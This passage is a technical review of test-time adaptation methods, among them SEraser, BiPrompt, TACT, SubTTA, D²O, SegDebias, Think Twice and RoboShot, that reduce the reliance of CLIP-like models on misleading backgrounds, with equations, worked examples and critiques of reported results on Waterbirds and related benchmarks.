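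### ViT-L/14 and BLIP-2

Ma and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds experiment with a larger CLIP model and with BLIP-2, which connects an image encoder to a language model.

| Model | Measure | Unadapted | Masking | SEraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | average | 83.71 | 85.48 | 87.78 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | worst group | 32.87 | 40.81 | 58.88 |
| BLIP-2 | average | 57.65 | 54.38 | 55.56 |
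| BLIP-2 | worst group | 28.19 | 35.05 | 34.74 |

The larger CLIP model's average and worst-group accuracy both rose by about as much as ViT-B/32's worst-group accuracy did. Without adaptation, the larger model has higher average accuracy than ViT-B/32 but lower worst-group accuracy, so being more accurate overall did not protect it from misleading backgrounds.

With BLIP-2, average accuracy fell by two points, and masking did very slightly better than SEraser in the worst group. Both left that group well below the 50% expected from guessing. An average of 57.65% on a two-class task suggests that BLIP-2 can barely tell "waterbird" from "landbird" to begin with. SEraser relies on the model having learned the causal features. If it hasn't, making it undecided about the background leaves it little else to base its prediction on.

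BLIP-2 did much better on the other two datasets. On CamelDeer, it recognised 97.2% of the worst group without SEraser and 98.4% with it. The desert background that misleads CLIP therefore hardly affects BLIP-2, which suggests that images designed around one model's shortcut may not be difficult for another. On SpiderCrab, SEraser raised BLIP-2's worst-group accuracy from 82.8% to 95.6%.

### When the background carries information

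Masking and SEraser both treat the background as something to remove. Sun and colleagues object to this in general, because context often helps identify an object, and cropping and masking both discard it. On ImageNet-S, a set of ordinary photographs with outlined objects, they found that CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder scored 66.5%. A version of CLIP fine-tuned to read masked images scored only 57.9%, while Alpha-CLIP, which receives the outline but keeps the background, scored 68.9%. The masked-image version was fine-tuned for a different task, dividing images into labelled regions, so masking alone does not explain its low score.

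Other evidence on how well CLIP handles masked images is mixed. In *Learning to Generate Text-grounded Mask for Open-world Semantic Segmentation* (2022), masked images matched the text for their target object better than full images did, presumably because the mask removed distractions. *Learning Mask-aware CLIP Representations for Zero-Shot Segmentation* (2023) shows examples in which CLIP recognised cut-out foreground objects but misclassified cut-out background regions, possibly for lack of context. The two findings are compatible, since a horse is recognisable without its field, whereas a patch of plain colour could be sky, water or a wall.

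Alpha-CLIP shows the other side of the trade-off, because a model that keeps the background in view can still be misled by it. It beat ordinary CLIP on everyday photographs, where the background usually matches the object. On Waterbirds, where the two often conflict, its worst-group accuracy was only three points above CLIP's and eight points below that of masking.

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies LLaVA-1.6, a model that answers questions about images. When an object was missing from a scene, the model still reported it in 56% to 65% of cases. Retraining the model to ignore associations between objects and their context lowered the rate to between 12% and 23%. Because context can also help recognition, the paper also counts the answers that changed from right to wrong. SEraser needs the same check. Waterbirds,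 CamelDeer and SpiderCrab can reveal little about such losses, because the background helps only half the time in Waterbirds and never in the other two. CamelDeer and SpiderCrab contain no animals in their usual surroundings, so they include no case like the half-buried crab in the example above.

### BiPrompt

*BiPrompt*, a January 2026 workshop paper by Gupta, Das and Sethi, extends SEraser by replacing random erasure with erasure guided by the model's attention. It also adjusts the text vectors, on the grounds that CLIP may favour some class names.

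For the images, BiPrompt uses Grad-CAM to compute a map $m$ of the regions that most influence the prediction. It multiplies the image by $m$ to get a foreground and by $1-m$ to get a background. This assumes that CLIP relies on the regions it should rely on. Ma and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to an image of a spider on a beach and found that CLIP attended mainly to the beach. In that case, BiPrompt would keep the beach as the foreground and erase the spider. The tests on Waterbirds, CamelDeer and SpiderCrab do not show whether this happens, because Gupta and colleagues used SAM rather than Grad-CAM to find the background for all the adaptation methods in those tests.

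The loss for this part, as printed, is

$$L_{\text{BSE}} = \text{KL}\big(p(x_{fg})\,\|\,p(x)\big) - \beta \cos\big(p(x_{bg}),\, p(x)\big)$$

The first term brings the predictions for the foreground and the full image together. According to Gupta and colleagues, the second should push the predictions for the background and the full image apart. But the method minimises the loss, and a minus sign in front of the cosine makes the loss fall as these two predictions become more alike. In the beach example, the prediction is 95% crab for the sand and 45% crab for the whole photograph, so the cosine is 0.67. If the prediction for the photograph rises to 70% crab, the cosine rises to 0.94 and this term falls, although the answer is now wrong.

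The sign may be a misprint that does not appear in the code. But even with a plus sign, the term would push the predictions for the background and the full image apart when both suggest the correct class, as when a waterbird swims on water. SEraser's uniform target avoids this because it only requires that the prediction for the background favour no class.

The paper's description of SEraser also departs from the original. The introduction correctly says that SEraser maximises entropy on auxiliary images, but the equations show a loss that makes the prediction for a randomly erased copy agree with the prediction for the full image. If the erased copy showed only sand, that loss would encourage CLIP to classify it as a crab, which is the opposite of what SEraser does. The complete loss, both for SEraser as described there and for BiPrompt, also contains a cross-entropy term, which needs a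 label. The paper does not say where the label comes from, but it is presumably a pseudo-label.

For the text, BiPrompt moves each class vector $t_c$ towards the average $\bar{t}$ of all of them:

$$\hat{t}_c = \alpha\, t_c + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{t}$$

The method learns $\alpha$ during adaptation. The effect on an image vector $v$ follows from taking the dot product:

$$v \cdot \hat{t}_c = \alpha\, v \cdot t_c + (1-\alpha)\, v \cdot \bar{t}$$

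The last term is the same for every class, so as long as $\alpha$ is positive, re-centring can change the gaps between the class scores but not their order. CLIP also divides by the length of each vector, which can alter the order slightly when there are many classes. With two classes whose original vectors are equally long, the new vectors are also equally long, so the order stays the same. Re-centring alone therefore cannot correct any answers on Waterbirds, CamelDeer or SpiderCrab. Any improvement there has to come from the other parameters that BiPrompt updates, which the paper calls "normalization weights" without specifying them further.

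Gupta and colleagues report these results for ViT-B/32, in percent. The upper three rows show worst-group accuracy, and the lower three show accuracy on the difficult classes.

| Dataset | SEraser | BiPrompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 65.3 | 66.6 | 1.3 |
| CamelDeer | 91.6 | 92.8 | 1.2 |
| SpiderCrab | 94.7 | 95.4 | 0.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 42.8 | 44.1 | 1.3 |
| CUB-200 | 28.9 | 31.0 | 2.1 |
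| ImageNet-A | 49.7 | 52.2 | 2.5 |

All the differences favour BiPrompt, but in the worst groups they are about as large as the variation that Ma and colleagues measured between runs of SEraser. On SpiderCrab, 0.7 points is about two pictures out of 250. Gupta and colleagues give no error bars, and their figures for SEraser and the other methods match the published ones to the last digit shown, so they probably copied them rather than rerunning the methods. They also don't test the two additions separately. On CUB-200, the original SEraser with randomly placed patches had already reached 30.9%, within 0.2 points of BiPrompt.

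## Causal trimming: removing unstable directions from the representation

DeYO can detect when a prediction doesn't depend on the object, but it doesn't change the prediction. SEraser can change it, but works best when a segmenter locates the background. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces TACT, which looks for misleading information in the representation, the vector that a model computes from an image, and subtracts it before the model predicts a class. TACT uses neither entropy nor pseudo-labels to decide what to remove, so a confident mistake can't distort its adaptation in the way it distorts Tent's.

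Causal trimming assumes that a model has usually learned the causal features fairly well even when a shortcut dominates its predictions. Earlier research on ordinary classifiers supports this. The method also assumes that a non-causal feature corresponds to a direction in the representation, much as in word vectors, where the step from "man" to "woman" resembles the step from "king" to "queen".

### How TACT works

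In an ordinary classifier, the last layer holds one weight vector $q_j$ for each class $j$, called its prototype. The score of the class is the dot product of the prototype and the image's representation $z$. CLIP's text vectors play the same role. For each test image, TACT goes through these steps:

1. Make $n$ altered copies of the image that keep the causal content and vary the rest, and compute their representations $\tilde z_1, \dots, \tilde z_n$.
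2. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction $e_1$ in which these representations and $z$ differ most, then the direction $e_2$ at right angles to it in which they differ most, and so on.
3. Remove the first $m$ directions from $z$.
4. Remove them from the prototypes too, and average the results with those from earlier images.
5. Choose the class whose averaged prototype gives the highest score.

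For step 2, TACT computes the mean $\bar z$ of the $n+1$ representations and the matrix

$$\Sigma = (z-\bar z)(z-\bar z)^\top + \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\tilde z_i-\bar z)(\tilde z_i-\bar z)^\top$$

The directions $e_i$ are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, sorted by how much of the variation each accounts for. (The paper's formula for the mean has an extra factor of $n$, evidently a slip.) Steps 3 and 4 multiply the representation and every prototype by the same matrix $P$, which takes out the part of a vector that lies along the first $m$ directions ($I$ is the identity matrix):

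$$P = I - \sum_{i=1}^{m} e_i e_i^\top, \qquad \hat z = Pz, \qquad \hat q_j = Pq_j$$

After averaging the trimmed prototypes within batch $k$ to get $\hat q_j^{(k)}$, TACT updates the running average:

$$\bar q_j \leftarrow \frac{k-1}{k}\,\bar q_j + \frac{1}{k}\,\hat q_j^{(k)}$$

Trimming the prototypes affects an image's score only because of the averaging, which also weakens directions that TACT found in other images. Removing only the image's own directions from the prototypes wouldn't change its score, because the trimmed image has no component left along them. The averaging makes TACT an online method, although TACT carries over a set of directions rather than its own predictions.

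### A two-dimensional example

In an invented example, the first coordinate of a representation describes the bird and the second describes the background. Positive values favour "waterbird". A waterbird on land has the representation $z = (1, -2)$, and the difference between the two prototypes, waterbird minus landbird, is $\Delta q = (2, 2)$. The score is the dot product of these two vectors, $2 - 4 = -2$, so the model wrongly answers "landbird".

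Suppose that three altered copies show the same bird in other surroundings and have the representations $(1.2, 0)$, $(0.8, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$. The mean of these and the original is $(1, 0)$. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.08 in the first coordinate and 8 in the second, so the background direction accounts for 99% of the variation. TACT removes this direction, which leaves $\hat z = (1, 0)$. The score is now 2, which gives the right answer.

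The running average can help when an image's own copies don't reveal the background direction. If all earlier images varied along the background direction, the averaged prototypes differ by $(2, 0)$, and the untrimmed waterbird also scores 2.

Trimming doesn't always help, as three more waterbirds show:

| Image | Representation | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| On land, clear view | $(1, -2)$ | −2, wrong | 2, right |
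| On land, unclear view | $(-0.5, -2)$ | −5, wrong | −1, wrong |
| On water, clear view | $(1, 2)$ | 6, right | 2, right |
| On water, unclear view | $(-0.5, 2)$ | 3, right | −1, wrong |

Liu and colleagues prove three propositions about such cases, for two classes and for an image trimmed along its own directions. Let $y$ be the true label, $+1$ or $-1$, and let $\alpha_i$ and $\gamma_i$ be the components of $z$ and $\Delta q$ along $e_i$. The score, counted as positive when it favours the true class, has a removed part $R$ and a kept part $K$:

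$$y\, z\cdot\Delta q = R + K, \qquad R = y\sum_{i\le m}\alpha_i\gamma_i, \quad K = y\sum_{i>m}\alpha_i\gamma_i$$

By Proposition 1, trimming corrects an error if $R$ is negative, $K$ is positive, and $R$ is larger than $K$ in absolute value. The first bird in the table meets these conditions, with $R = -4$ and $K = 2$. When the model is wrong, it is enough to check that $K$ is positive, because the other two conditions then follow. The second bird has $K = -1$, so removing the forest leaves the answer wrong.

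Proposition 2 gives conditions under which the trimmed representation still contains enough causal information. It assumes an ideal classifier that uses only causal features and is always right. Trimming preserves that classifier's answer if the removed directions contributed less than its whole score for the true class, including when they contributed nothing or counted against that class. If the ideal score was 3 and the removed directions supplied 1 of it, the remaining 2 still gives the right answer. If they supplied 4, the remainder is $-1$ and the information is lost.

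According to Proposition 3, a correct answer stays correct if the removed part contributed nothing or counted against it. If the removed part supported the answer, this guarantee requires the real and ideal classifiers to agree about what remains. The last bird in the table fails this condition. The model had recognised it only because of the water, much like the half-buried crab that SEraser misclassified.

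All these conditions involve the true label, so a user can't check them on a test image. The propositions describe what trimming does but don't indicate how often it helps.

They also take the directions as given, but PCA may find them only roughly. If it returned $(0.6, 0.8)$ for the background direction instead of $(0, 1)$, the first bird's score after trimming would be 0.8. With $(-0.6, 0.8)$, the score would be $-1.12$ and the answer would stay wrong. Trimming preserves causal information if that information doesn't change between the copies and lies at right angles to everything removed. Liu and colleagues note that nothing in their models' training enforces this. They also tested independent component analysis, which doesn't require right angles, on bird recordings. It did better than the unadapted model but worse than PCA.

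### Results on images, sound and text

None of the experiments used CLIP. For images and sound, the model was ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with the same basic design as one of CLIP's image encoders but trained as an ordinary classifier. For text, it was DistilBERT, a small language model. The five datasets differ in what changes between training and use:

- **Birdcalls** has 724 test recordings, which the model sees as spectrograms (pictures of the sound). Microphones, habitats and bird populations differ from those in training.
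- **Camelyon17** has 85,054 images of tissue with or without a tumour. Staining, scanners and patients differ.
- **CivilComments** has 133,782 online comments to classify as toxic or not. In the training data, mentions of certain demographic groups go with toxicity.
- **ImageNet-R** has 30,000 artistic and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- **ImageNet-V2** has 10,000 photographs collected years after ImageNet by the same procedure.

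The table gives accuracy in percent, except for Birdcalls, which uses macro F1 (a score that combines precision and recall and counts every species equally), and CivilComments, which uses worst-group accuracy. The TACT-adapt variant trains the model on TACT's predictions as pseudo-labels.

| Dataset | No adaptation | DeYO | TACT | TACT-adapt | TACT minus DeYO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdcalls | 22.74 | 23.29 | 31.14 | 31.25 | +7.85 |
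| Camelyon17 | 62.31 | 69.64 | 70.17 | 83.70 | +0.53 |
| CivilComments | 55.38 | not run | 71.80 | 71.98 | – |
| ImageNet-R | 41.83 | 46.87 | 43.59 | 48.81 | −3.28 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 62.97 | 62.96 | 63.33 | 63.44 | +0.37 |

TACT clearly beat DeYO only on Birdcalls. Its lead on Camelyon17 was smaller than DeYO's variation between runs, and DeYO did better on ImageNet-R. Liu and colleagues compared plain TACT only with methods that don't train the model, and it came first among these on all five datasets.

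TACT-adapt beat DeYO on all four datasets where both were run, including by 14 points on Camelyon17. But TACT-adapt also trains with a loss from an older method, SHOT, that favours confident predictions spread evenly over the classes. SHOT alone reached 48.79% on ImageNet-R and 80.28% on Camelyon17, so trimming may have contributed little to TACT-adapt's results on these two datasets. Trimming clearly helped on CivilComments, where SHOT's worst-group accuracy fell to 13.93%.

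CivilComments is also the closest of the five to Waterbirds, because it has a known shortcut and a worst-group measure. Liu and colleagues targeted the shortcut by adding harmless sentences, such as "This is a post about females and males", to each comment, which changes the groups mentioned but not the toxicity. Trimming the representation alone raised worst-group accuracy from 55.38% to 67.84%, and adding the averaged prototypes raised it to 71.80%. With the larger language model BERT, which started at 67.62%, TACT added only 2.1 points.

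A developer who knows the shortcut could also use the same alterations during training. Training this way gave 64.60% on CivilComments, less than TACT achieved on the original model. It gave 74.09% on Camelyon17, more than TACT's 70.17%, and 29.86 on Birdcalls, slightly less than TACT's 31.14. Applying TACT to the retrained models improved all three results by 0.7 to 4.2 points.

TACT is slow because it generally needs 128 or more copies of each image. With 128 copies, the Birdcalls test took 112 seconds, compared with 7 to 17 seconds for the other methods that don't train the model. The published results also depend on labels, because Liu and colleagues chose every method's settings by its accuracy on the test data. This treats the methods alike, but it shows each at its best, and a user without labels couldn't choose settings this way. Batch size hardly matters, and TACT's accuracy on ImageNet-R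 was 43.53% with one image at a time.

### What the augmentations vary

TACT can only remove what differs between the copies. For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2, Liu and colleagues used AutoAugment and RandomAugment, standard procedures that apply changes such as rotation, shearing and shifts in colour or contrast to the whole picture. Neither procedure replaces the background. If the copies of a waterbird on land differ in colour but all show a forest, the background coordinate stays near $-2$ in each. PCA then finds a colour direction, TACT removes it, and the score remains $-2$.

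Liu and colleagues' example images seem to contradict this. Grad-CAM on images from ImageNet-R showed that, after trimming, predictions depended less on the branches around a snowbird and the sea around a diver. Colour changes may affect how the model represents water or leaves, so trimming could indirectly reduce its reliance on some backgrounds. But a few selected images can't show how often this happens, and the paper includes no test on Waterbirds or any other image dataset with misleading backgrounds.

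To vary the background properly, the copies would have to show the same bird in front of different scenery, which requires cutting the bird out of the image. Anyone who can do that can also mask the background, as in the experiments with SEraser, and would have to show that trimming adds a benefit beyond masking.

*FACTOR* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also alters test images to counter shortcuts. It works with models that locate objects described in words. The shortcuts named in the paper, such as brightness and texture, can be varied with a simple change to the whole image.

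Colour and texture can also be causal. Liu and colleagues give the example of a strawberry, whose colour helps to identify it. They tested several kinds of alteration, with these results for TACT:

| Alteration | Birdcalls | Camelyon17 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 22.74 | 62.31 | 41.83 | 62.97 |
| Colour changes | 31.14 | 70.17 | 41.78 | 61.88 |
| AutoAugment | 27.61 | 72.04 | 43.29 | 63.33 |
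| RandomAugment | 32.19 | 79.71 | 43.59 | 62.99 |

Removing the directions found through colour changes made no real difference on ImageNet-R and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by about one point. One would expect this if colour helps identify objects in ordinary photographs.

The tissue images raise a more serious problem, because altering them may change causal and non-causal features together. The colour changes for Camelyon17 imitate differences in staining between hospitals, which do not indicate whether there is a tumour. But the stain also makes the cell nuclei visible, and their colour, density and texture can be signs of disease. With AutoAugment and RandomAugment, removing the first direction alone made the model less accurate, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this direction contained causal features. The two high figures in the table come from keeping it and removing later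 ones.

This contradicts TACT's rule of removing the direction of greatest variation. Without labels, a user would have had no reason to make the exception. It is also surprising that RandomAugment, a general procedure, did almost ten points better than the alteration designed for stained tissue. Trimming evidently helped on Camelyon17, but perhaps not because it isolated the difference in staining.

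Liu and colleagues treat the choice of alteration as a setting to search over, and say the most effective way to choose is to test the options on a small labelled sample of the test data. This is sensible, but a user with such a sample could also compare TACT with other methods or check whether adaptation does harm.

In principle, TACT could be applied to CLIP simply by using text vectors in place of the prototypes, but the dominance of one direction in CLIP's image features could cause problems. This direction accounts for 56% to 65% of the features' variance, according to *Covariance-aware Scoring* (2026). That figure describes differences between images, whereas TACT analyses altered copies of one image. But if the copies also differ mainly along this direction, whatever the alteration, TACT would remove it first and might need to remove many more directions to reach the background.

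### Subspace alignment

In *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation*, Zeng, Bao and colleagues (2026) use the class descriptions to decide what to keep from CLIP's image vectors. Their method, SubTTA, addresses two problems. Damage to an image or an unusual style can shift all image vectors relative to the text vectors. Image vectors also contain information irrelevant to the task, which they call visual nuisance. In their example, CLIP mistakes a dog for a bird because of the blue sky behind it.

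SubTTA first finds the main directions of the text vectors. It puts the $r$ most important ones into the rows of a matrix $B_T$, and does the same for recent image vectors to get $B_V$. It then adjusts the normalisation layers of the image encoder to bring the two sets of directions closer together, by minimising the squared chordal distance

$$L_{\text{align}} = r - \lVert B_T B_V^\top \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sin^2\theta_i$$

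where $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two subspaces. The loss is zero when they coincide. Because it compares the subspaces as wholes, it doesn't force the strongest image direction, which may reflect brightness or style, to match the strongest text direction.

The second step projects each image vector $v$, written as a row, onto the text directions and discards the rest:

$$\text{Proj}(v) = v\,B_T^\top B_T$$

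SubTTA then runs an existing method, such as Tent or one that groups similar images, on the projected vectors.

With the ViT-B/16 encoder, SubTTA reached 32.15% accuracy on severely damaged ImageNet images, compared with 24.54% for unadapted CLIP and 30.06% for BATCLIP, the best earlier method tested. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, it reached 76.33%, against 73.79% for BATCLIP. The benefit was smaller on three ImageNet variants without artificial damage, where adding SubTTA to other methods raised their accuracy by 0.56 points on average. The evaluation measures overall accuracy but not worst-group accuracy, so it doesn't test the dog-and-sky example.

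There is a mathematical reason to doubt that the projection would help with such an image. CLIP's score is the dot product of the image vector with a text vector, so anything at right angles to all the text vectors already has no influence on the scores. If the projection keeps every direction that the text vectors span, then

$$\text{Proj}(v)\cdot t_c = v\cdot t_c$$

for every class, and the ranking of the classes stays the same. The sky can mislead CLIP only through the part of its effect that lies along the difference between the "bird" and "dog" vectors, and the projection keeps that part.

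On Waterbirds, the two class descriptions span only two directions. Keeping both leaves every answer unchanged, but keeping only the stronger one gives both classes the same score, because that direction is the average of the two text vectors. With hundreds of classes, the projection can drop weaker text directions and so change some answers. It can also shorten the image vector. Dividing by this smaller length makes CLIP's predictions more confident, which affects methods like Tent. Either effect could explain why accuracy fell when Zeng and colleagues removed the projection. They also found that projection without alignment made Tent worse, which they attribute to confident errors.

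The remaining step, alignment, adjusts parameters that all images share, so, like Panda's shared average, it suits a disturbance common to many images, such as noise. Nothing in this step would make the encoder rely on the dog instead of the sky.

### Correcting retrieval and priors with D²O

*D²O* (Luo, He and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) identifies two ways in which methods that rely on cached examples fail. First, the stored images most similar to a gull in a forest may be other forest scenes, mostly of land birds, which then count as evidence for "landbird". The paper calls this retrieval confounding. Second, CLIP's scores, which these methods use as a starting point, or prior, may favour certain classes in certain environments.

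D²O computes three things for each image. The first is a version of the image vector with less information about style, used to find stored images with similar content. To get this version, D²O uses the covariance of differences between features to estimate which directions respond to irrelevant changes, an idea close to TACT's. The second is a coordinate that describes the style or environment. The third is a corrected set of class scores. D²O keeps a running average of how far the scores lean towards each class in a given environment, and uses it to correct the scores of new images from that environment.

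Unlike Panda's correction, this last one can differ from image to image. Suppose forest images score on average 2 points higher for "landbird" than for "waterbird", while images of the sea show no such difference. The correction then lowers the "landbird" lead of a gull in a forest from 1.5 to $-0.5$, so the gull is classified as a waterbird, and leaves the score of a gull at sea unchanged.

Luo and colleagues report the clearest gains on benchmarks where style or environment changes strongly, and smaller gains on others. Their abstract gives no figures and doesn't mention worst-group accuracy. They also prove a limit on how much errors in the estimated correction can change the log-odds between classes, so a prediction with a large enough lead stays the same. Such a prediction can still be wrong.

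The gull example also shows the risk. An average lead of 2 points for "landbird" in forests may come from the trees, or from the birds themselves if most of those in the forest pictures are landbirds. Without labels, the average alone doesn't separate the two. A finch in the forest with a lead of 1.5 would receive the same correction as the gull and be misclassified as a waterbird. In the Waterbirds test set, the mix of birds is the same on both backgrounds, so a difference between the two averages would come from the background. But landbirds outnumber waterbirds on both, so the birds themselves would also shift each average towards "landbird", and the correction could cause some landbirds to be misclassified. In ordinary photographs, where habitat and species usually agree, the correction could introduce more errors than it fixes.

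## Segmentation and text guidance: correcting the prediction without adapting the model

TACT and D²O carry information over from earlier images, so a mistake can affect later ones. Another approach is to correct the prediction for each image separately, without learning anything from CLIP's predictions. Most of these methods use outside information, such as an outline of the bird or a text description of the background. All the models in this section are vision-language models.

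### Making the background neutral

SegDebias, the method that Wu and Cai propose, changes the picture and leaves CLIP as it is. The user first names the part of the image that defines the class, which is the bird in Waterbirds and the hair in CelebA. The method then has four steps:

1. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, draws a box around the bird, and SAM traces the outline inside the box. For hair, a model trained to label the parts of a face does this job.
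2. SegDebias blanks out the bird and compares the remaining background with every class prompt.
3. It changes the pixels of the background until all the prompts are equally similar to it.
4. It puts the bird back, and CLIP classifies the new picture with the usual prompts.

Let $x_b$ be the image without the bird, $f$ CLIP's image encoder, $t_i$ the text vector of class $i$, and $\delta$ the change to the background pixels. Step 3 solves

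$$\min_\delta \sum_{i<j}\big[\cos(f(x_b+\delta),t_i)-\cos(f(x_b+\delta),t_j)\big]^2$$

(The printed formula adds $\delta$ to the image vector, but $\delta$ is evidently meant to be added to the pixels, because step 4 requires changing them.) The search stops when no two similarities differ by more than 0.001. CLIP multiplies similarities by 100, so the scores then differ by at most 0.1. With two classes, the background alone therefore gives neither class a probability above about 52.5%.

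Unlike SEraser, SegDebias doesn't change the prompt, so it doesn't weaken the evidence from the bird. But it balances the background only when the bird is absent. The encoder processes all parts of a picture together, so the background may bias the prediction towards one class again when the bird is put back.

The table gives accuracy in percent before and after SegDebias. The method uses no labels, but it uses the segmenter and the name of the relevant part.

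| Dataset | CLIP model | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 45.3 | 71.6 | 84.4 | 88.2 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 25.8 | 36.4 | 79.8 | 74.8 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/32 | 41.5 | 50.2 | 69.1 | 61.1 |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 81.6 | 87.6 | 85.1 |

The 26-point gain with ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds is almost the same as SEraser's with that model. The smaller models benefited much less. Their average accuracy fell by five and eight points, and their worst-group accuracy stayed at or below chance. Wu and Cai present these results as evidence that the method works across models and don't explain the lower averages.

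The paper also reports tests of simpler backgrounds with ViT-L/14. Keeping only the bird and masking everything else gave 56.5% in the worst group. Pasting the bird onto a random noisy background gave 64.3%, and searching for a neutral background scored about seven points higher than that. Filling the background with Gaussian noise gave only 33.9%. The paper describes the two noisy backgrounds in nearly the same words, so the 30-point difference between them is hard to interpret. At the least, it suggests that a meaningless background can still favour one class.

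The strongest competitor in the comparison was Orth-Cali, which uses a description of the spurious feature to remove its direction from the text vectors. With ViT-L/14, it reached 68.8% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds, only 2.8 points below SegDebias, and it needs no segmenter. Contrastive Adapters, which trains small additional layers on labelled data, reached 86.9% with the same model.

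Step 3 takes less than 70 milliseconds per image on average on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. This excludes the time Grounding DINO and SAM take to process each image, which Wu and Cai don't report. The total time per image is therefore longer, possibly much longer.

### Letting CLIP find the object

A separate segmenter may be unnecessary, because CLIP's image encoder computes a vector for each patch of the picture before it summarises the whole. *Think Twice* (Lu, Pan and Wang, 2025) uses these vectors to locate the object, then classifies it alone.

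The method keeps the patch vectors of recent images in a queue, of length 28 on Waterbirds. It reduces each vector to three numbers with principal component analysis and sorts the patches into three clusters. For each cluster, it makes a picture with everything outside that cluster blanked out. CLIP compares the three pictures with the prompt "a photo of a bird" and keeps the best match. It then compares that picture with "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird".

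The order of the two questions matters because a forest may make CLIP score "landbird" above "waterbird", while the prompt "a photo of a bird" gives neither class an advantage. The method still relies on CLIP to find the bird, but it doesn't strengthen a class prediction that CLIP has already made.

The supplement to *Think Twice* reports results for two CLIP models, obtained without labels or a named spurious feature. One of the datasets is UrbanCars, where the task is to classify a car as an urban or country type and the background can be misleading.

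| Dataset | CLIP model | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/32 | 43.68 | 61.84 | 69.85 | 77.88 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-H/14 | 49.69 | 62.46 | 85.40 | 92.60 |
| CelebA | ViT-B/32 | 78.89 | 81.11 | 84.27 | 85.02 |
| CelebA | ViT-H/14 | 82.15 | 83.00 | 84.74 | 85.00 |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/32 | 16.80 | 22.80 | 51.70 | 56.90 |
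| UrbanCars | ViT-H/14 | 6.80 | 58.80 | 55.90 | 77.60 |

Unlike SegDebias, the method raised average accuracy every time. Its two results on UrbanCars depended heavily on how well the model found the object. ViT-B/32 had trouble separating the cars from distracting objects such as stop signs, and most of the errors remained. ViT-H/14, which uses smaller patches, outlined the cars better.

Lu and colleagues compare several ways of locating the bird by accuracy, inference time, peak memory on one graphics processor, and the quality of the mask. For mask quality they use the Dice score, which relates the overlap of two regions $A$ and $B$ to their sizes:

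$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

The score is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that don't overlap. Waterbirds has no outlines for its test images, so the reference is the mask from Grounding DINO and SAM. The score therefore measures agreement with these models' output, including any mistakes in it.

About three quarters of the extra time goes into computing the patch vectors and adding them to the queue, which requires an additional pass through the encoder. The clustering itself takes little time. Lu and colleagues set the queue length separately for each dataset, from 12 to 50, and a user without labels would have little basis for choosing it.

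### Describing the shortcut in words

CLIP places images and texts in the same space, so a text description of the background can be used instead of an outline of it. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) presents RoboShot, which gets these descriptions from a language model. The language model might answer "water background" and "land background" when asked for the spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds. CLIP's text encoder turns the two phrases into vectors, and their difference gives a harmful direction $v$. RoboShot gets a helpful direction $u$ in the same way from the language model's answers about the birds' true characteristics, for example "short beak" and "long beak".

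RoboShot then removes the harmful direction from the image vector $x$ and adds to the helpful one:

$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{x\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \frac{x\cdot u}{u\cdot u}\,u$$

The subtraction depends on the image. It removes the forest component from an image of a gull in a forest and the sea component from an image of a gull at sea, whereas Panda subtracts the same vector from both.

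Adila and colleagues illustrate this with an image of a landbird over water. The image's vector has a water component of 0.7 and a landbird component of 0.3. The class "landbird" has components of −0.4 and 0.6, because CLIP associates it with land, and "waterbird" has the opposite values. The landbird score is $-0.28+0.18=-0.10$ and the waterbird score is $+0.10$, so CLIP misclassifies the image. Suppose the language model's description gives a slightly inaccurate harmful direction, with components of 0.9 for water and 0.1 for landbird. Removing this direction leaves the image with components of −0.02 and 0.22, which raises the landbird score to 0.14. CLIP now classifies the image correctly despite the inaccuracy.

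A bad description has the opposite effect. If the language model listed a real feature of the bird as spurious, and the harmful direction became 0.1 water and 0.9 landbird as a result, the landbird score would fall from −0.10 to −0.31.

The results on Waterbirds vary widely between models. The table shows accuracy in percent, using descriptions from ChatGPT and no labels. ALIGN and AltCLIP are models similar to CLIP.

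| Model | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9 | 54.4 | 80.7 | 82.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3 | 45.2 | 88.7 | 79.9 |
| AltCLIP | 35.8 | 54.8 | 90.1 | 78.5 |
| ALIGN | 50.3 | 41.0 | 72.0 | 50.9 |

RoboShot made ALIGN worse on both measures, and two of the other three models lost about ten points of average accuracy. On CamelDeer, Ma and colleagues found that it lowered the worst-group accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 from 66.40% to 60.80%, or about 14 more errors on the group's 250 pictures. This is surprising, since a language model should easily connect camels with deserts. Perhaps the language model's description was right, but the text vector for "desert" didn't match what CLIP encodes about the desert in these pictures.

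RoboShot's worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on the language model. With ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, it was 54.4% with ChatGPT, 39.9% with GPT-2, 36.5% with LLaMA and 32.4% with Flan-T5. In five of the twelve combinations of a weaker language model and a dataset, it was lower than that of unadapted CLIP, so Adila and colleagues' table only partly supports their claim that RoboShot still beats CLIP when the language model is weaker.

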